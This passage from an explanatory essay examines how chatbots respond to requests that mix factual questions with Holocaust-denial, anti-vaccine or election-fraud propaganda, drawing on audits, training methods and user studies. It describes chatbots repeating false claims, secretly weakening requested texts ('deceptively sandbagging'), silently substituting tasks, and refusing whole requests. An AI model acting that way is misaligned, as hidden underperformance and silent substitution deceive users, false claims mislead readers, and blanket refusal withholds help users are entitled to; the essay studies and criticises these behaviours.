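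The Index doesn't show why the models differ. Clark guessed that Claude's score might reflect Anthropic's attention to safety, but said the research couldn't answer the question. The Index also can't show how Grok would have scored after its November post about the gas chambers, since the ADL had finished testing by then. The ADL warned that the models were changing and that newer versions might score differently.

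English-language scores may also make the models look better than they are in other languages. The ADL published a further test in July 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *ADL* reports that its main finding was that widely used chatbots, "without exception", were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Along with the student's result in Uzbek, this suggests that model-written denial may be easiest to get in some of the languages with the fewest published rebuttals.

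### False claims in the news

Models can also spread falsehoods without being asked to. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests the major chatbots on ten false claims from the news. It asks about each claim neutrally, then with a leading question, and then as a propagandist would. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

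Much of the increase in falsehoods came from chatbots refusing less. They declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If they corrected the claim whenever they neither declined nor repeated it, their share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%.

Worse answers are also part of the explanation. About 26% of the prompts that chatbots answered in 2024 produced a falsehood, compared with 35% in 2025. Web search may be partly responsible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that it made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but also led them to amplify misinformation. According to The Decoder, Russian propaganda networks target chatbots, and in August 2025 NewsGuard tested whether chatbots would repeat an invented insult that one network had attributed to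 the leader of Moldova's parliament.

The Decoder also reports that Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%, while Perplexity, which had debunked every claim the year before, repeated almost half. Each chatbot was asked about ten claims in three ways and so gave only 30 replies. Claude's 10% is three replies, so small differences between chatbots mean little.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that eleven chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. This may not be an improvement on August's higher rate, because NewsGuard had changed the claims and the number of chatbots. NewsGuard tested the same eleven again in May 2026, but its public summary doesn't give an overall rate.

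These rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would endorse Holocaust denial or the claim that vaccines cause autism, because historians and doctors have rebutted both in print for years. The audits are a better guide to how chatbots handle new fraud claims during a vote count, when a chatbot that searches the web may find the accusation before any official has answered it.

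## What to do when one request mixes a question with propaganda

A model that reliably recognises denial claims must still handle messages that both ask about a claim and request propaganda for it. A user might ask how the SS ventilated the gas chambers at Auschwitz and then request an essay arguing that the chambers were for delousing. The model would withhold a useful answer if it refused the whole message, and would write denialist text if it did everything the user asked.

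### Which requests come apart

The ventilation question and the essay don't depend on each other, so a model can answer the question fully and decline the essay. Similarly, if a user pastes in an article denying the Holocaust and asks for a summary followed by talking points, the model can write the summary and decline the talking points. The summary shows the user what the article argues, whereas the talking points are meant to persuade other people.

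Other requests are for a single text that informs one reader and could mislead another. If someone wants equally persuasive cases for and against the existence of the gas chambers, the main problem is making them equal. The evidence is so lopsided that a model could do this only by inventing support for the deniers or leaving out much of what historians know. Some disputes do include a question with a strong case on each side. A model can argue both sides of whether a state should make vaccination compulsory and still say that vaccines don't cause autism.

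How a model should handle a request for a debate brief depends largely on the motion. If the motion is that the law should punish Holocaust denial, neither side needs a denial claim, so the model can argue both sides as strongly as possible. But a student assigned to defend the motion that fraud decided the 2020 election needs the usual arguments for that claim, and the model has to decide how to present them.

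It is harder to help a novelist who wants a speech for a denier or a company that wants sample denialist posts for training moderators, because both may need text that sounds convincing with no rebuttal beside it.

### What each response gives up

Doing one part of a request and declining another is called partial compliance. Replacing the requested text with a related one, such as an account of the claim with its rebuttal, is called reframing. These are the main alternatives to refusing or complying outright, and each has a cost. For the user who wants a denialist article summarised and turned into talking points, the possible responses compare as follows:

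| Response | What an honest user loses | What a propagandist can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | The summary and any explanation of the article's errors | The original article |
| Summarise the article critically and openly decline the talking points | The talking points | Little beyond the original article |
| List the article's claims, attributed to its author, with a rebuttal beside each | An uninterrupted version to study or practise against | The list of claims, after deleting the rebuttals |
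| Write short or unpolished talking points | Detail and style | Nearly everything |
| Write talking points that are secretly feeble | A usable text, and any warning that it is unusable | A weak text that he can improve |

Full refusal achieves very little here. The user already has the article, so the only thing the model withholds is criticism of it.

Offering a shorter or plainer version of the denialist text as a compromise gives the teacher or debater something worse and hardly protects the strangers who see it. A two-sentence post about cyanide residues may reach more people than a careful essay, and clumsy prose can make a post look more like an ordinary person's honest opinion.

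### Why a secretly weakened text is dishonest

Giving propagandists deliberately bad work may keep them from trying another model and leave them with a leaflet that persuades nobody, but it could also mislead people with legitimate uses, because the model usually can't tell who is asking. A history teacher might unknowingly give the feeble leaflet to a class, or a company might train its filter on posts that no real denier would write, and neither would know to look elsewhere.

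The model would also be deceiving its user, since handing over a finished text implies a genuine attempt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. The document calls doing less without saying so "deceptively sandbagging". It asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" and be open about not helping, though Claude need not give its reasons. Even when an operator has restricted what Claude may discuss, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere.

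When an assistant declines to write the denialist part of a request, it is usually better to explain why, since the user may not already know the reason. The explanation can be one sentence, such as "This claim is false, and your readers wouldn't see the evidence against it."

Anthropic's honesty rules don't treat a requested essay as Claude's own assertion, so Claude wouldn't break them by writing a persuasive leaflet that denies Auschwitz, even though the leaflet would mislead its readers. Claude would break them by secretly writing a weak one, because that would mislead the user. A model can avoid misleading the readers or the user by openly declining to write the leaflet.

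OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 has a rule that fits the ventilation question and the essay request well. A model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and then try to follow the remaining instructions, refusing altogether only if there is no way to proceed. The passage is mainly about tasks beyond a model's abilities, so applying it to text that the model declines to write takes some interpretation.

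A model can also mislead its user by replacing the task without saying so. If a user asks for a leaflet defending the delousing claim and the model writes one rebutting it without comment, the user may not notice until after printing it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions this silent reinterpretation as one way models avoid complying. Li, Wang and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified each reply by what it did, because models sometimes announced a refusal and then complied, or announced compliance and then refused.

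The models complied fully with 17% of requests and partially with 4%. Safety filters blocked another 2%, and nearly all the remaining replies were refusals. About 90% of the refusals were explicit. In 55% the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it supplied an alternative. Another model classified the replies, and it agreed with people about 83% of the time on whether a reply supplied an alternative. Supplying one is better for a doubter, who may never take up an offer but may read a paragraph already in the reply.

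The models cited ethical or legal grounds in 70% of the refusals and gave no reason in 23%. Neither kind of refusal suits denial very well, because a doubter who is told only that a leaflet would be harmful, or is told nothing, still doesn't know what is wrong with its argument.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which replaced the comply-or-refuse method in GPT-5 in August 2025, encourages models to supply alternatives. Yuan and colleagues describe two training stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out restricted detail, and a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives. In the second, it writes its own replies and receives a reward that combines helpfulness and safety. A reply can score well for helpfulness by doing the task or, when the task is off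 limits, by serving the user's wider goals and well-being.

The general guidance suits dangerous instructions much better than propaganda. An account of explosives without quantities or procedures withholds what a bomber needs. But leaving the details out of a denialist leaflet doesn't stop it from spreading denial, and may make it harder to check. The useful lessons for denial are to answer questions directly, and to decline to write the leaflet but offer an alternative.

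OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. On malicious prompts, the newly trained model's safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a scale from one to four. Some of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal one point and can give a concrete alternative three, even if no one wants the alternative.

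The human ratings are more convincing. Three to five people compared the two models' replies to each of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policies. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the older one's 30%, and called the rest ties. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe and 87% of the older one's. GPT-5 beat the earlier o3 on helpfulness by a similar margin, 56% to 32%. All these prompts concerned illicit behaviour. The reviewers also hadn't made the requests themselves, so they may have been easier to please than a user who had just been refused.

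GPT-5's unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than o3's. On questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This improvement may not apply to denialism, since a mild denialist post may persuade as many people as a harsh one.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that aims to keep a model refusing the same requests while steering the wording of its refusals towards explanation and alternatives. This is closer to the right response to a request for a denialist leaflet than writing a more general, less detailed leaflet would be.

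### How users rate refusals and partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* is the best-known study of partial compliance. In it, 480 Americans each rated eight chatbot replies. They read a neutral question and imagined having a particular motive for asking it. For example, they imagined asking "How do vaccines work?" either as a medical student or as someone writing a speech that falsely claimed vaccines were harmful. The chatbot's reply, written in advance, was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal. The study did not test openly answering one part of a request and declining the rest.

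In the "partial compliance" replies, the model sounded cooperative but was deliberately vague, and never said that it was holding anything back. These replies were a mild form of the secretly weakened text. The participants liked them much better than the other refusals. The approximate average ratings, on a scale from one to seven, were:

| Reply | Helpful | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
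| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Vague answer that didn't admit it was vague | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a related suggestion | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Participants rated a reply that hid its omissions about as transparent as one that openly refused and gave a reason, presumably because they couldn't see what was missing. Users' ratings are therefore a poor way to check whether a model is being open with them.

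The vague replies scored lower for helpfulness than a full answer, by about 0.8 points when the imagined motive was innocent and about 2.1 when it was malicious. If real users react similarly, secretly weakening a reply mostly fools honest people, because propagandists notice that the text is useless to them.

*Let Them Down Easy!* presents vague replies as a promising design for models, and treats it as a problem that reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked them last. Anthropic's standards give some support to that ranking, because Askell and colleagues count deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people as a form of dishonesty. A vague answer to "How do vaccines work?" is also worse than a full one, which the medical student deserved.

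A newer experiment suggests that explaining refusals helps only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 answers, some true and some false, from a simulated chatbot. For most participants, the chatbot also refused two or four of the questions, with or without giving a reason, such as having found conflicting information.

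When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of five. When there were four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. This modestly supports answering every part of a mixed request that a model can answer, since a user who gets fewer refusals may mind the remaining ones less.

Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognised the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusing some questions also didn't make the chatbot's other answers seem more accurate. So we shouldn't expect users to trust a model's answer about autism more because it declined to write an anti-vaccine post. Nahar and colleagues studied refusals for lack of information and avoided polarising subjects such as politics and religion, so people might react differently, and probably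 more strongly, to a refusal about denial.

Neither experiment included a reply that answered one part of a request and openly declined another. Users also may not see a substitute as help. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who turn to models for mental health support, counts redirecting the conversation to another topic as a kind of refusal. Users are more likely to welcome a substitute if it serves their original purpose.

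### A worried parent's request

A mother tells a chatbot that her sixteen-month-old son stopped using words a month after his MMR vaccine. She asks whether the vaccine caused autism, and asks the chatbot to write a post warning the other parents in her group.

The model should first tell her that a child who loses words should see a doctor promptly, whatever the cause, and will probably need a hearing test. Losing words doesn't prove that he has autism. The model should then say plainly that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, and it can point her to the large Danish study. If she asks about the vaccine's risks, the model should tell her that it can cause fever, a rash and occasionally a seizure brought on by fever.

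Her own evidence is the timing, so a good answer has to explain it. Children usually have their first MMR dose early in their second year, and some autistic children lose words during that same year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a million vaccinated children 5,000 would lose words at some point in their second year even without the vaccine. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 96 a week:

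5,000 ÷ 52 × 4 ≈ 385

About 385 families would therefore see a child lose words within four weeks of the vaccine by coincidence, and to each of them the vaccine would look like the cause. Researchers can tell coincidence from causation only by checking whether vaccinated children develop autism more often than unvaccinated ones, as the Danish study did.

The model would take a sentence or two to decline to write the warning. It could say that the post would tell other parents something untrue, and that some might leave their children unprotected against measles. It has no reason to accuse her of spreading misinformation, since she hasn't posted anything and is frightened for her son.

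She presumably wants to help other families and feel less alone, so the model can write a different post straight away. It could say that her son has stopped using words, describe the signs that made her seek an assessment, and ask how other parents arranged theirs. The model could also draft notes for the doctor and a report to the federal database of suspected vaccine reactions. Both would give the vaccination date, because the people who read them can weigh the timing against other cases.

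The post for the group shouldn't mention the vaccine. If it gave the vaccination date and added that the timing was probably a coincidence, someone could delete the second part and have a warning made entirely of true statements. Without the date, the post remains a request for advice however much someone cuts from it. She may rightly object that the date is part of her story. She can add it herself, but the model doesn't have to write it into a post meant to alarm other parents.

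If she insists, the reply should depend on what she adds. If she only repeats the request, the model has no new reason to write the post, so it can decline more briefly and leave its offer open. It shouldn't repeat all the evidence or lecture her. It also shouldn't soften its answer to "the science is unclear" because she is upset.

She might ask for the post to present the claim as her personal opinion. The model should decline this too, because the words "I believe" would make little difference to a parent deciding whether to vaccinate, and someone could easily remove them. If she says that the CDC's website supports her, that is a fair point and deserves an answer. The model can explain that failing to rule out a link is different from finding one, and that even according to this page, there is strong evidence against a link for MMR.

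She might instead want a post calling for more autism research or opposing compulsory vaccination. The model can do its best work on either if the argument doesn't depend on the false claim. If she sends her own draft of the warning for editing, the model can point out the false sentence and offer a correction, but it shouldn't polish the text around that sentence.

Declining the post also shouldn't end the conversation. She may next ask whether to delay her son's second dose. Children in the United States usually get it between ages four and six, so she has time to discuss it with his doctor, although waiting becomes riskier if measles is spreading nearby.

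### What remains when someone deletes the caveats

Anyone can turn a text into propaganda by rewriting it, but a reframed text protects readers better if a propagandist would have to rewrite it than if he could just delete a few lines. The mother's post meets this standard easily because it never mentions the vaccine, but most other substitutes have to discuss the denial claim.

A critical summary of a denialist article passes only if it explains each claim by showing why it is wrong, leaving no separate list of claims to use as talking points. Including counterarguments, which the Anti-Defamation League looked for in summaries, isn't enough. The model can also write talking points for someone who has to answer the article, because they would still explain why the article is wrong if a reader removed every qualification.

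When a user asks for equally persuasive cases for and against the existence of the gas chambers, writing both is the worst response, because the denialist case is complete on its own. A model can instead offer an account of how historians know about the killings, raising each objection alongside the evidence that answers it. Anyone who deleted the answers would be left with scattered objections and no argument connecting them.

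Notes for a student debater are easier to misuse. If they pair each argument about the 2020 election with its likely reply, someone could delete the replies and be left with a list of accusations. Turning that list into a speech would still take work, and the student needs the arguments to prepare, so the risk seems acceptable. Limiting the notes to accurate statements would only partly solve the problem, since GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate arguments.

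In the novelist's dinner scene, the uncle's lines are acceptable if he keeps responding to his niece, because taken out of the scene, they read as half of a quarrel. The model should tell the novelist that it wrote the scene this way, because making the uncle less convincing without saying so would be another case of secretly weakening a text.

Some novels need the uninterrupted speech. Askell and colleagues mention fictional propaganda as a difficult case, in which Claude has to weigh the value of creative work against the possibility that someone is using fiction as a shield. A model could write the start and end of the speech and convey the rest through the audience's reactions, but a novelist may reasonably find that inadequate.

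Sample denialist posts written for moderators contain no caveats, so no reframing can make them acceptable. But a filter must also be trained on posts it should allow, or it may learn to block anything that mentions both Auschwitz and cyanide. A general-purpose model can write many of these, such as sincere questions someone might ask after seeing a denialist video, or rebuttals that explain Fred Leuchter's sampling errors.
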